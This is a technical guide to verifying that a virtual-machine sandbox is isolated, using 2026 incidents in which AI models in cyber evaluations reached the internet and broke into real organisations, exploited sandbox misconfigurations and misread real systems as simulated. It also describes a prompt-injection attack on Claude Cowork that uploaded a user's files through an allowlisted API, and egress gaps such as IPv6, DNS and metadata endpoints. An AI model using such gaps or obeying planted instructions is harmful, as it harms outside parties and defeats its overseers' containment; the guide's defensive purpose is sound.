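# Verifying that a sandboxed virtual machine is isolated before an untrusted workload runs

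## What the check must establish, and why the guest cannot be asked

A virtual machine is a computer made in software. A program on a real machine gives it a processor, memory and a disk, and an ordinary operating system runs on these much as it would on hardware. Operators use virtual machines to run untrusted code, such as a malware sample, a stranger's upload or an AI agent (a language model that issues commands and acts on the results), because damage inside the machine should stay inside it. A virtual machine used this way is called a sandbox. Verifying its isolation means establishing, before the untrusted code starts, that nothing in the sandbox can reach a network, use a credential or exchange data with an outside program unless the operator meant it to.

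The host is the physical machine together with the software that runs the virtual machine and controls its devices. The guest is the virtual machine's own operating system and everything that runs in it. The virtual machine monitor (VMM) is the host program that creates the virtual machine and emulates its devices; QEMU and Firecracker are examples. A microVM is a virtual machine with few emulated devices, so it starts quickly and suits work that needs a fresh sandbox for every task.

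### The evaluation failures of 2026

On 30 July 2026 the AI developer Anthropic disclosed a failure of this kind. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which its Claude models worked on security exercises and could have obtained internet access. In six runs, a model reached the open internet and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Four of the six involved the same organisation, so Anthropic counted three incidents. The exercises were capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the environment, which belonged to an outside testing company called Irregular, was able to reach the internet. Anthropic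 attributed the discrepancy to a misunderstanding between the two firms.

Anthropic checked its own transcripts only because OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability. Anthropic began reading the transcripts on 23 July, stopped all cyber evaluations the same day, and had identified the three incidents by the 24th. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July, though it was still trying to reach one of them when it published. The two it had reached had not noticed the incidents. The earliest incident dated from April, so the fault had gone undetected for roughly three months, as the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, pointed out in a letter to the company.

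The true interval was longer, because the first search had missed a break-in from January 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Anthropic added it as a fourth incident on 9 September, bringing the total to seven runs. Anthropic explained that it had delegated the first search to an AI agent because of the volume, and that the search had missed a set of transcripts from environments that also had internet access. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case of similar severity. Reviewing transcripts on that scale is a laborious way to learn that a network path was open, and it can miss incidents, as the first search did.

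None of the Claude models had to defeat the sandbox. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction stating that, by Anthropic's account, the models did not escape, because the environment had been connected to the internet all along. An operator who had spent months hardening the VMM against break-outs but had never checked the route table would have been just as exposed. Anthropic lists careful validation of every internet access path before the evaluations began among the measures that would have helped reveal the problem sooner. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) conceded that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify that configuration before every evaluation. The problem was not limited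 to one supplier, as the same post reports that a review of Anthropic's internal evaluations found various sandbox misconfigurations that models had made use of, though none led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* agrees that internet access was "unintentionally made available". The two accounts are less consistent about the extent of the fault. Irregular traces the issue to a single evaluation scenario, whereas Anthropic says that each of its three July incidents involved a different fictional scenario. Neither post identifies the setting that was wrong. Irregular reports that the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually late, after hundreds of turns. A route can therefore stay open through thousands of uneventful runs, and those runs are hardly any evidence of isolation because they reflect what the models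 happened to try.

Other developers had used the same supplier. According to CTV News, Meta said in early August that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of its models unintended internet access during an evaluation, and that the model had hacked another company. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) also names OpenAI as an Irregular customer whose models compromised outside organisations. In September, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, Google acknowledged that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during tests at Irregular in May, and said that the model had stopped on its own each time. The headline's "escaped" is again the wrong word. In Republic World's *Google Gemini Hacked 3 Companies in Cybersecurity Test*, an Irregular spokesperson attributes the incidents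 to the same issue that had affected the other laboratories.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported a case that looks similar. Its *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, covers 122 runs of a cyber exercise across seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the live internet. The important difference is that AISI had deliberately switched on internet access, so that the agents could download tools and the test would reflect what a capable human attacker can do. The virtual machines kept the agents separate from AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break out of them.

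A check before the AISI runs would have found an open route and correctly passed it, because the plan allowed it. The mistake was in the plan, and AISI says it will now justify internet access each time. An isolation check can only compare a machine with somebody's statement of what the machine is supposed to reach. If two organisations hold different versions of that statement, as Anthropic and Irregular evidently did, they need to agree on one written version before the check is useful. Irregular has said it plans a clearer process for documenting each challenge's setup with its customers.

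### Who is trusted

An operator who checks isolation has to decide which components to trust. From here on, we assume that the entire guest is untrusted, including its kernel (the core of the operating system, which controls every program above it), and that the host and the checker are trusted. The checker is the program that verifies isolation, and it runs on the host or elsewhere outside the guest.

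"Trusted" means only that the host reports its own state accurately, so a query on the host will show if a firewall rule is missing. The host may still be misconfigured, and the check must establish whether it is. Nothing in Anthropic's or Irregular's accounts suggests that an attacker had tampered with the machines underneath the exercises. The route was open, and a careful check from outside the environment should have found it.

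The checker must also run where untrusted code cannot bypass it. *Isolation Levels*, by the independent AI evaluation organisation METR, describes how this works in Hawk, METR's platform for running evaluations in sandboxes. Hawk makes two checks before a sandbox starts. The runner, which drives the evaluation and also executes code from the task's author, checks the sandbox settings that the task supplies. The server that admits workloads to the cluster checks the final specification of each workload, whoever submitted it. METR tells its operators to assume that task code can bypass everything the runner does, and says the runner's check gives useful error messages but no security guarantee against malicious code in the runner. METR treats the server's check as the enforcement boundary because it also covers requests that task code sends directly to the cluster. However, a runner with the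 right permissions can still change its sandbox's network policies, which the server's check does not cover.

This division does not cover attackers who already control the host. Against them, a check that runs on the host is useless, and the operator needs evidence from a source they don't control, such as statements signed by hardware.

### Three claims of absence

"Isolated" is too vague to test. For a sandbox that should have no contact with the outside, it means that the sandbox has no network route out, no usable credentials, and no live channels to anything outside. A single counterexample is enough to disprove any of these claims.

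The network claim is false if even one packet from the guest arrives at a machine the guest should not reach. METR's list of what an ordinary Hawk sandbox cannot reach includes the internet, the operator's private cloud network, the interface that controls the cluster, and the cloud metadata service, an address from which a virtual machine can fetch its settings and often temporary credentials. The list also includes external name lookups, because a program can hide data in the names it asks for, so a sandbox that can only look up names can still leak data.

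The credential claim fails if the guest holds, or can obtain, one secret that some outside service accepts. An expired key on the disk is harmless because it isn't usable, but a working one may sit unnoticed in an environment variable or in the memory of a restored snapshot. The secret need not have been put there for the workload. Hawk does not run an agent's commands in the same process environment as the runner, because they would execute as the runner's own user, with access to its credentials and files. A credential can also outlast the sandbox. Even if the guest has no route over which to use a stolen key today, the key can leave in an output file and work from somewhere else.

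People most often forget the claim about live channels, because a channel need not look like a network. Shared folders, a serial console and vsock (a socket connection between guest and host that needs no network card) all carry data across the boundary. One of Hawk's configurations gives the virtual machine no network card. Where the operator has allowed some internet hosts, traffic to them runs over a channel to the host and through a proxy there. An inspector who checked only for a network card would miss the sandbox's entire internet connection. That connection is intentional and the proxy restricts it, but the card could also be missing if the connection were unintended or unrestricted.

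Some channels bypass the virtual machine entirely. Several model providers offer web search, or code execution on their own servers, as a tool the model can call. METR warns that a sandbox's network rules do not govern such tools and advises operators to treat enabling one as granting network access. With such a tool enabled, an agent in a fully sealed machine can still query the web, because the part of the agent that sends the query runs outside the machine.

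The claims are too strong for most real work if they allow no exceptions. Someone has to send commands into the sandbox and collect results, which Hawk does through a small command service in each sandbox. An operator can instead verify that nothing crosses the boundary except the items on a written list. The list has to be short enough for a person to read, and the claim offers no protection against anything on it.

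Claims of absence, such as "no route out", are also hard to prove. Even after a thousand failed connections, the next address or protocol might work, and one success would refute the claim. Listing everything that could carry data, which the host can do, therefore gives better evidence than collecting failed connections.

### Why the guest's own report is weak evidence

There are three reasons not to rely on the guest's own report of whether it is isolated, although the easiest check would be to start the guest and have it list its network interfaces, try a few websites and report back.

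The most obvious reason is that the guest's answers can be forged. Whoever controls the guest's kernel controls what every program in the guest reads, including the operator's own checking program. A command that lists network interfaces can omit one. Even before the untrusted workload runs, trusting the guest's answers means trusting the whole history of its disk. The operator can assume the guest is clean only if they built the image and nothing has run in it since, but images come from third parties, and operators reuse machines and restore snapshots.

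Even an accurate report from the guest cannot establish that it is isolated, because the rules that determine where its packets go exist only on the host. Inside the guest, a network card appears as a device with an address, whether the host forwards its packets, translates their addresses, drops them or hands them to a proxy. On the more restrictive of Hawk's virtual machine networks, a name lookup inside the guest returns a placeholder address, and traffic from a program that ignores the proxy settings goes through the proxy anyway. An accurate report can also become outdated without any change in the guest, because an administrator can add a route on the host.

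The Claude incidents are an example of this problem in which the observer inside is an AI model. According to Anthropic, its internal research model spent significant time testing whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that it was a full replica. Mythos 5 mistook genuine security certificates for fakes because it did not recognise their issuers, and read the year on the system clock, 2026, as a sign that the system was staged. How much of the evidence was really ambiguous is open to dispute. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same outputs one at a time, without the preceding context, they were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system, and Anthropic now describes the original reasoning as biased. For an operator, it makes little difference whether the observer lacked the evidence or misread it, because its report was wrong either way.

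Errors of this kind spread to whoever relies on the report. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the fact, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated. The company made a related mistake in July, when it stated what the models had believed based on what they had written. In September it said that it should have avoided such strong claims.

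The last reason is that an interface can mislead even when nobody is lying and nothing relevant is hidden, as METR shows with gVisor. An ordinary container is a group of restricted processes that share the host's kernel. gVisor puts a second kernel between the processes and the host's kernel. This second kernel runs as an ordinary program and handles the sandbox's requests itself, so an exploit written for the host's kernel reaches gVisor's code instead. That makes the boundary stronger, but METR notes that gVisor "can look less isolated if you measure it naively" and gives three readings that wrongly suggest weaker isolation.

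| What a test inside the sandbox examines | Ordinary container | gVisor | What is true on the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating a user namespace (a private set of user identities in which a process can act as administrator) | Fails | Succeeds | The namespace exists only within gVisor |
| Writing to the file that triggers emergency kernel commands | Blocked | Allowed | The write never reaches the host |
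| Reading the status of the system-call filter | Filter active | Reads 0, meaning no filter | Calls do not reach the host's kernel directly, and a filter on the host confines gVisor itself |

A script that scored sandboxes on these readings would rank the weaker one higher on all three. Other readings happen to rank them correctly. For example, the kernel's table of internal symbols is populated in an ordinary container but empty under gVisor. No rule can reliably correct for the error, because gVisor makes up all of these values. METR advises judging an attempted break-out by whether it reached the host, and disregarding how dangerous an interface looks.

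gVisor is not a virtual machine, and the example concerns the kernel boundary rather than the network. The reasoning carries over all the same. In a virtual machine the VMM emulates the devices that the guest sees, and an administrator in the guest has full power over a kernel that belongs to the guest alone. Signs of great power inside say nothing about reach outside.

Guest reports are useful only as warnings that isolation may have failed. If a program in the guest reports that it has reached an outside server, the operator should stop and investigate, and that server's log can show whether the connection happened. A report that the program reached nothing is very little evidence that the guest is isolated.

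### Evidence from outside

There are three ways to check isolation without relying on the guest's own report. Reading configuration means inspecting, on the host, the settings and running state that determine what the guest can reach, such as the devices the VMM has attached and the routes and firewall rules behind them. Probing means deliberately trying to cross the boundary and observing from outside whether anything gets through. Attestation means obtaining signed evidence about a machine's state, which a party elsewhere checks.

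Any of these checks can break down partway, because a query times out, a tool is missing, or the checker cannot parse the output. A fail-closed procedure treats each of these as a failure and refuses to run the workload, while a fail-open procedure starts it anyway. METR built the stricter of Hawk's two isolation levels to fail closed. If a cluster lacks the hardened runtime that this level requires, Hawk refuses the run rather than falling back on a weaker sandbox. If a task asks for network access that the operator has not granted, the run stops before any of its samples begin. This strictness can be inconvenient. If an operator forgets to list a host that the task needs, Hawk gives no warning, and connections to that host fail inside the run.

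## Reading the network configuration from the host

A guest's packets can leave only through something the host provides, so the operator can trace their route without relying on the guest. The trace starts at the network devices that the VMM has attached and follows each one to the part of the host that receives its packets. It then continues through the bridges, routes and firewall rules that determine where the packets go next. If no path reaches an outside machine, the guest is isolated from the network in the state that the operator read.

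### From the virtual card to the host's routes

*QEMU's new -nic command line option* (Huth, 2018) explains that a virtual network interface in QEMU has two separate parts. The front-end is the card that the guest's operating system detects, such as an emulated Intel e1000. The back-end is the host mechanism QEMU uses to exchange packets with everything else. The same card can be paired with any back-end, so the checker needs to know which back-end each card uses.

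The command `info network` in QEMU's monitor, a control console on the host, prints these pairings for a running machine. The checker should also run `info pci`, which lists the devices on the guest's PCI bus, because an operator can assign a physical network card directly to the guest. This card has no back-end in QEMU and does not appear in the network listing. The host's firewall never handles its packets either, so the card should fail the check unless the plan includes it.

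If the start command includes no network options, QEMU creates a default network card with the "user" back-end, according to its manual. The option `-nic none` overrides this. A diagram in QEMU's *Network emulation* shows the back-end connecting the guest, at 10.0.2.15, to the internet through a built-in firewall and DHCP server, with a DNS server at 10.0.2.3. The firewall blocks only incoming connections, so a guest started without network options has whatever internet access the host has.

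QEMU's user back-end is easy to overlook from the host. QEMU opens ordinary connections on the guest's behalf, so the back-end needs no administrator privileges and adds nothing to the host's list of network interfaces. Firewall rules for forwarded traffic don't affect it, because the packets leave the QEMU process as the host's own traffic.

QEMU's `restrict=on` setting stops a guest on this back-end from contacting the host or sending packets through it. According to the manual, the setting does not affect explicit forwarding rules. One kind of rule passes the guest's connections to an outside address, or to a program that QEMU starts on the host for each connection. A checker that finds `restrict=on` therefore still has to read the forwarding rules.

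Other back-ends send the trace in other directions:

| Back-end | Where the guest's packets go | What the checker reads next |
|---|---|---|
| user | Into QEMU's own network code, then out as connections from a host process | The restrict setting, the forwarding rules, and the firewall rules for the host's own outgoing traffic |
| tap | To a virtual interface on the host | That interface's bridge, routes and firewall rules |
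| bridge | Onto a host bridge, `br0` by default | Every other member of the bridge |
| socket, stream, dgram | To another virtual machine or a proxy | The network configuration at the far end |
| l2tpv3 | Through a tunnel to another machine, router or firewall | The far end of the tunnel |
| af-xdp | To a named host interface, around the host's usual firewall tables | The network behind that interface |

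Older start commands need extra care because QEMU's legacy `-net` option connects every network card and back-end to one emulated hub, which copies traffic between all its members. Huth gives the example of a command with two cards, a user back-end and a tap back-end. Whoever wrote it probably wanted two separate networks, but each card receives the other's traffic and can use both back-ends, even if one of the networks was supposed to be closed.

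For a tap back-end, the trace continues in the host's network settings. The tap interface may belong to a bridge, which is a software switch. Members of a bridge exchange data directly, without using the host's routes, so a physical network card on the same bridge puts the guest on the local network even if the host has no routes. The label "isolated" can also mislead. In *Network without forward mode*, a thread on the libvirt-users mailing list, a user wanted a network for which the management software libvirt would set up nothing. The reply explained that even an "isolated" network has a bridge, since its machines could not otherwise connect to each other, and that the user really wanted no network.

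The checker then reads the IPv4 and IPv6 routes and the settings that let the kernel forward packets between interfaces. On Linux, it must read them in the network namespace where the VMM runs. A namespace is a private copy of the network stack, with its own interfaces, routes and firewall. Operators often start a VMM inside one, and the host's main tables then don't describe the VM's network.

The firewall rules are the last part of the configuration to read. Linux applies them at different hooks: forward for packets passing through the host, input for packets addressed to the host itself, and output for packets the host sends. A rule at one hook has no effect at the others. The command `nft list ruleset` prints all the rules in the current firewall system, but it may miss rules loaded through the older iptables system. It also omits filters that run as small programs in the kernel, such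 as those of Cilium, the network layer under METR's Hawk. The checker has to know which systems the host uses and query each one.

### Why the live state matters more than the file

These checks all examine the running machine, even though reading the file used to request it would be simpler, because the actual configuration can differ from the requested one.

In the Launchpad bug report *default nic device created even though supplied by configfile*, a QEMU 4.1.94 user defined one network card in the configuration file, but `info pci` listed two Ethernet controllers in the running machine. The user concluded that QEMU had also added its default card because it did not count a card defined in the file as a networking option. Adding `-nic none` to the command removed the extra card. The ticket expired without a resolution when QEMU moved to another bug tracker, so this is one user's observation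 of an old version. Still, anyone who reviewed only the file would have missed the second card, which probably had a route to the internet.

Configuration files can also go out of date after startup. *virsh*, the manual for libvirt's command-line tool, distinguishes a virtual network's live state from its stored configuration. An administrator can update either or both, but by default, updating an active network changes only the live state and leaves the file unchanged.

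Templates cause a related problem on larger platforms, where software generates the final settings from several inputs. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* advises operators to read the generated values before a sensitive run. It warns that when a sandbox uses a proxy, the list of allowed domains is empty because the allowed hosts are in a separate network policy. Someone who checked only the list would wrongly conclude that the sandbox couldn't reach anything.

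The file is still needed as a record of the machine's intended configuration. If the live state differs from it, the run should stop even if the live state is safe, because the difference means that somebody misunderstands the machine.

### Isolation as reachability

The isolation this trace checks informally can be defined exactly with a graph. Its nodes are the guest, the host's interfaces, bridges and route tables, every program that relays traffic, and every outside machine. An arrow runs from one node to another if the configuration lets some packet pass from the first to the second. The guest is isolated if no path leads from it to an outside machine. If the operator has written an allowlist, which names the only destinations the sandbox may reach, then every outside machine the guest has a path to must be on that list.

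This graph can contain paths that no packet could take, such as one where the first arrow admits only IPv4 and the next only IPv6. But every real path appears in the graph, so if there is no path from the guest outwards, the guest is isolated. If there is one, the checker has to work out whether any single packet could travel all of it.

*Header Space Analysis* (Kazemian, Varghese and McKeown, 2012) presents a general method for checking network configurations. A packet's header is the part that carries its addresses and other delivery information. The method treats a header as a string of L bits, regardless of what the bits mean, so each possible header is a point in the space {0,1}^L. A string of 0s, 1s and x's, where x stands for either value, describes a region of that space. For example, the region 10xx contains the four four-bit headers that begin with 10.

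Each switch, router or firewall becomes a transfer function T, which takes a header h arriving at a port p and returns the set of headers and ports that come out. A router returns the same header at another port. Address translation changes the header, and a firewall that drops the packet returns the empty set. A further function, Γ, represents the cables: it moves a packet from one end of a link to the other. To find what can travel from a to b, the method composes these functions along each path and takes the union over all paths:

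R(a→b) = ⋃ Tₙ(Γ(Tₙ₋₁(… Γ(T₁(h, p)) …)))

The calculation starts with every header that a could send. Each device removes or alters some of these headers, and R is the set that reaches b. If R is empty, no packet from a can reach b. Otherwise, the operator can run the devices' functions in reverse to find which headers a would have to send, and so get a concrete packet to investigate.

This analysis covers more than test packets can, because a program cannot try 2^L headers one at a time but can subtract one region of headers from another in a few operations. Kazemian and colleagues applied their tool, Hassel, to Stanford University's backbone network. It verified reachability constraints between two subnets in 13 seconds and found all the forwarding loops in under ten minutes. According to reading notes on a later paper, *Real Time Network Policy Checking using Header Space Analysis* (2015),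 the Stanford network had more than 757,000 forwarding entries and 1,500 access rules. A single sandbox host has a tiny fraction of that number, so computing time is no reason to skip the analysis.

Amazon has applied the same idea to customers' cloud networks. *Reachability Analysis for AWS-based Networks* (Backes, Bayless and colleagues, 2019) describes Tiros, a tool that builds a logical formula from three inputs. The specification describes how each kind of network component behaves, such as the order in which a firewall applies its rules. The snapshot lists the components and settings of one network. The query is a question about that network, such as whether any machine is open to the internet on a given port. An automated solver then decides whether any packet satisfies the formula.

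In one version of the formula, the solver may switch each arrow in the graph on or off, subject to conditions on the packet. For a network card with the address 10.0.0.5, one condition reads:

(source address ≠ 10.0.0.5) ⇒ the arrow from the card to its subnet is off

The solver searches for an assignment of header bits that leaves a complete path enabled. If it proves that none exists, no packet of the kind the model describes can get from the source to the destination. Tiros does this analysis without sending any packets.

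Backes and colleagues timed two solvers on 10,000 randomly chosen customer snapshots from December 2018. The faster one had a median time of 1.39 seconds and a maximum of 2.6 seconds. It could usually handle artificial networks of 100,000 virtual machines, but on one design with a vast number of distinct paths, it took almost an hour for 10,000 machines, while the other solver took 81 seconds. The paper also reports that, before deploying new network designs, the investment firm Bridgewater Associates used Tiros to check them for routes by which data could leak.

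Such a proof covers only what its model represents. In the version of the formula above, Tiros represents a packet by its protocol, two 32-bit addresses and two port numbers. IPv6 addresses have 128 bits, so "no path" in that model means no IPv4 path. Header space analysis leaves out the contents of a packet, on the assumption that they do not affect where it goes. That assumption holds for a router but not for a web proxy that reads a request before deciding whether to forward it.

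A snapshot can also become outdated while the analysis runs. *Real time Network Policy Checking Using Header Space Analysis*, a later paper by Kazemian, McKeown and other colleagues, notes that network state may change quickly while existing checkers need time to collect and analyse it. Its solution applies to networks with a central controller, which can check each proposed change. A sandbox host can approximate this by letting only one program change its network settings.

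Analysis of this kind can also show which changes would open a closed network. *Debugging Network Reachability with Blocked Paths*, by Bayless, Backes and colleagues, describes a tool that takes an unreachable destination and derives a path that would work if certain settings were changed. Amazon built it for customers who want a connection and cannot get one, but an operator checking isolation can use the result as a list of the settings that the isolation depends on. If only one setting blocks a guest from the internet, changing that setting by mistake will connect the guest.

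### A guest with an IPv4 rule and no IPv6 rule

Suppose a guest has one virtual card with a tap back-end, which appears on the host as `tap0`. The host forwards both IPv4 and IPv6 packets, and for both it has a default route through its physical card, `eth0`. An administrator has tried to isolate the guest with the only firewall rule on the machine:

```
table ip sandbox {
  chain forward {
    type filter hook forward priority 0; policy accept;
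    iifname "tap0" drop
  }
}
```

The rule drops every forwarded IPv4 packet that arrives from `tap0`, but it doesn't affect IPv6 because the word `ip` in the top line restricts the table to IPv4. No table covers IPv6, and Linux accepts packets that no rule blocks. The guest's IPv6 traffic can therefore go from its network card to `tap0`, through the IPv6 routes to `eth0`, and out to the internet.

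Header space analysis finds this path by subtracting the packets the firewall drops from those the guest can send. In a simplified four-bit header, the first bit is 0 for IPv4 and 1 for IPv6, and the other three bits are the destination. The guest can send any packet, written xxxx, where each x can be 0 or 1. The firewall drops 0xxx. That leaves xxxx − 0xxx = 1xxx, which contains every IPv6 packet.

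Whoever controls the guest's kernel can use the IPv6 path without the host's help by manually giving the network card an IPv6 address and a default route. Replies may never reach an address that the guest made up, but a single packet that arrives outside is enough to leak data. If a test from inside the guest tried only IPv4 addresses, every attempt would fail and the machine would wrongly appear isolated.

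The rule set has another gap, and this one affects IPv4 too. Packets addressed to the host itself pass through the input hook, where there is no rule, so the guest can connect to any service that listens on the host's side of `tap0`. If one of those services is a name server or a web proxy, it can carry the guest's data onwards. A corrected rule set closes both paths:

```
table inet sandbox {
  chain forward {
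    type filter hook forward priority 0; policy accept;
    iifname "tap0" drop
  }
  chain input {
    type filter hook input priority 0; policy accept;
    iifname "tap0" drop
  }
}
```

`inet` makes the table apply to both IPv4 and IPv6. The firewall now removes xxxx from xxxx and nothing is left. Turning off IPv6 forwarding would also have closed the route to the internet, but other software on the host may turn forwarding back on.

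The correction depends on the name `tap0`. If somebody adds that interface to a bridge, packets from the guest enter the host's routing code under the bridge's name, and neither rule matches them any more. Traffic between members of the bridge does not normally pass through these hooks. A checker that compared the rules with an approved copy would find no difference, because their text would be unchanged. The checker has to start at the guest's network card and trace the path its packets take to the rules.

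### Removing the device or filtering it

The corrected example uses filtered isolation, in which a network device exists and a filter limits what passes. In structural isolation, the device or route does not exist, so no rule has to block it. The administrator could have isolated the same guest structurally by starting it with `-nic none`, without writing any firewall rules.

Structural isolation, where the guest has no network card, is much easier to verify than filtering. The checker confirms that a list of devices contains no such card, whereas to verify a filter it must understand every rule, hook, protocol and interface name that could affect the result. If the firewall service fails to load after a restart, a filtered guest may have unrestricted network access, but a guest without a card stays disconnected until someone adds one. QEMU can add a card to a running machine, so the checker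 still has to read the live list of devices.

Removing the network card has a disadvantage, since many workloads need something from a network. METR mentions that on the Amazon machines its Hawk platform uses, a sandbox without a card gets no time service, so its clock drifts. A sandbox without a card may also still reach a network. If its traffic runs over vsock to a proxy, as it can in Hawk, the operator has only moved the filter to another channel and must verify it there.

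If the workload only needs a fixed set of packages or data, the operator can copy them onto the guest's disk before starting it and leave out the network card. This takes more preparation than opening a route to a package index, but it avoids the risk of misconfiguring a filter. An agent that must contact live services still needs a filter.

Docker's *Isolation layers* describes a network filter for coding agents, each of which runs in its own microVM on the user's computer. All outgoing TCP traffic, which carries most web requests, passes through a proxy on the host that checks each destination. UDP, a simpler protocol without lasting connections, is off by default, and ICMP, which the ping command uses, is blocked. Name lookups go to an internal resolver that applies the same policy, and sandboxes cannot communicate directly with each other. An operator who writes their own filter has to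 decide separately about each kind of traffic, as Docker did.

### Paths that filters miss

IPv6 is easy to leave open because it is often enabled by default. QEMU's user back-end, for example, enables both IPv4 and IPv6 unless the operator specifies otherwise.

A rule that redirects TCP connections on the usual web ports to a proxy does not affect UDP packets, which still follow the host's routes. Ping packets can also carry data out of the guest. According to QEMU's documentation, a guest on the user back-end normally cannot ping the internet, but it can if the host's administrator has allowed the relevant group of users to send pings. The checker should therefore read that setting too, even though it seems unrelated to virtual machines.

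Name lookups are harder to block because so much software needs them. A guest with no route to the internet may still be able to query a resolver on the host. If the resolver does not have the answer, it forwards the query, and any data hidden in it, to an outside server. In the graph, the resolver is a relay with an arrow pointing outwards. A sandbox that needs no outside names should have no resolver that forwards queries. If it needs a few, the operator can supply fixed answers.

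Cloud hosts also have a metadata service, usually at 169.254.169.254. This address is not on the internet, so a rule that blocks the internet but permits local traffic leaves it reachable. If the host forwards the guest's request, the service may treat it as the host's own, and the response can include working credentials. METR blocks this address for every sandbox on its cluster, along with 169.254.170.23, where Amazon's container service provides credentials. The checker should confirm that such addresses are explicitly blocked or that no route to them exists.

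A guest with no route to the internet can still reach it through another virtual machine on the same bridge, if that neighbour has a route out and the guest can log in to it or use an open proxy running on it. Backes and colleagues express this as a recursive rule for SSH, the standard protocol for remote logins: machine A can tunnel to machine B if A can connect to B directly, or if A can tunnel to a third machine that can connect to B. A checker that stops at the guest's immediate neighbours would miss a route through two machines, so it must either follow the chain to the end or confirm that the guest has no neighbours. QEMU's socket back-end can extend a shared network over several physical hosts, so a guest's neighbours are not always on the same host.

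### What an allowlisted service can do for the guest

An allowlist is usually a list of names, such as the address of a package index, and the filter compares each destination with it. The services behind those names have their own connections and functions, which a guest can use by sending requests to the services. An operator may therefore mistake the list for the full extent of the guest's outside contact.

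Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an attack on Claude Cowork, a product in which an AI agent works on a user's files and runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer. The machine's allowlist included api.anthropic.com because the product needs Anthropic's API to function. In the attack, which an outside party reported, a malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to an Anthropic account that the attacker controlled. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder, and uploaded them through Anthropic's file-storage function with the attacker's key. The proxy let the uploads through to the attacker's account because their destination was on the allowlist.

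No component had malfunctioned. The operator's allowlist permitted traffic to Anthropic, whose service lets anyone with an account store files. Anthropic concluded that an allowlist entry is better understood as a "capability grant", since an attacker can use every function available at an allowed address. In the reachability graph, the node for api.anthropic.com has arrows to all its customers' accounts. A checker that stopped at the allowed name would have reported one approved destination, even though the guest could send data to anyone with a key.

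Anthropic fixed this by adding another proxy that intercepts traffic to the Anthropic API and passes only requests carrying the token issued to that virtual machine, so it rejects an attacker's key. The proxy also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something on the guest's behalf. The allowed name stays the same, but the guest can no longer use it to act as a different customer.

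Anthropic placed this proxy inside the virtual machine, on the grounds that a request's origin can be identified only from inside the machine and that Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish a Cowork request from any other. This is a reasonable defence against the reported attack, which tricked the agent but left the guest's operating system intact. It is weaker if the whole guest is untrusted, as assumed here. Code that took control of the guest's kernel could presumably bypass a proxy running on it, and a checker on the host cannot rely on the guest to confirm that the proxy is still working.

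A proxy outside the guest can do part of the same job. The one in METR's Hawk can replace a request's main authorisation header with the operator's chosen credential, which would overwrite an attacker's key there. METR cautions that a key elsewhere in the request still gets through, and that such a rule restricts which pages the guest can visit but not which account it uses. The proxy also allows only requests that read data from ordinary allowed hosts, although a program can still hide information in the URL it requests.

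Package services deserve particular suspicion because almost every coding task needs one and operators tend to regard them as harmless sources of downloads. A package proxy that the sandbox was allowed to use played a part in the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Because a package proxy has its own network access and acts on requests from the guest, it belongs in the graph as a relay, and the operator has to trace its routes and permissions as well as the guest's.

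For each entry on an allowlist, the operator needs to know whether the service can forward messages, fetch addresses that the guest supplies, or store data that other people can read. The host's configuration contains only the service's name, so the operator has to consult the service's documentation. A large public service may also add a new function at any time without the allowlist changing.

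## Testing the boundary with live probes

An operator can work out what should happen to a packet by reading the configuration, but only if they find every rule and understand how the rules combine. A probe sends a real packet through the rules the host actually enforces. Even if the operator overlooked a second firewall system or considered only IPv4, the kernel handles the probe as it would handle the workload's traffic.

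A probe tests only the packets it sends, whereas reachability analysis covers every packet its model can describe. The two methods therefore miss different mistakes, and an operator should use both. AI Engineer's guide *Sandboxes and Execution Isolation* requires a "denied-egress test" as evidence for the claim that no direct network traffic can leave a sandbox.

### Building the test

To send packets from the guest's side of the boundary without relying on the untrusted guest, the operator boots a test image. This is a small disk that the operator built, which contains the probe program and has never run untrusted code. The test machine should start under the workload's configuration, including the interface name, with only the disk changed. If the workload uses `tap0` but the test machine uses `tap1`, a rule that drops packets from `tap0` will not apply during the test. The simplest solution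 is to run the test machine on the workload's own interface, shut it down, and then start the workload there.

The operator also needs a listener, an outside machine that records everything it receives over IPv4 and IPv6. It should include the name server for a domain the operator owns, so that lookups in that domain appear in its log. A public website is a poor substitute, because the operator can't read its logs and an outage there looks the same as a closed network. *Towards Network Containment in Malware Analysis Systems*, by Graziano, Leita and Balzarotti, describes a related problem: a malware sample's behaviour depends on outside hosts that the sandbox doesn't control, which makes the analysis hard to repeat.

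Before starting the probes, the operator begins recording packets on the host at both the guest's interface, `tap0`, and the physical card, `eth0`. *GQ* (Kreibich, Weaver and colleagues, 2011) describes a similar arrangement in a farm of machines for running live malware. Its gateway recorded traffic as it appeared on the infected machines' network, and a second recording captured all traffic at the outside connection. A guest on QEMU's user back-end has no tap interface, but QEMU's `filter-dump` object can record its packets instead. If the guest has a physical card assigned to it, its packets bypass both recordings, and only the listener can detect them.

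Each attempt should carry a new random token. Address translation and proxies change a packet's addresses, so the operator may not recognise it outside the sandbox by its source address, but a token in the contents or the requested name usually survives. A random name also stops a resolver from answering from its cache, which would hide that it forwards queries.

| Attempt from the test image | Mistake it can expose | Where to look for evidence |
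|---|---|---|
| TCP connection to the listener, over IPv4 and IPv6 | A missing forwarding rule, or one that covers only one address family | `eth0` recording and listener's log |
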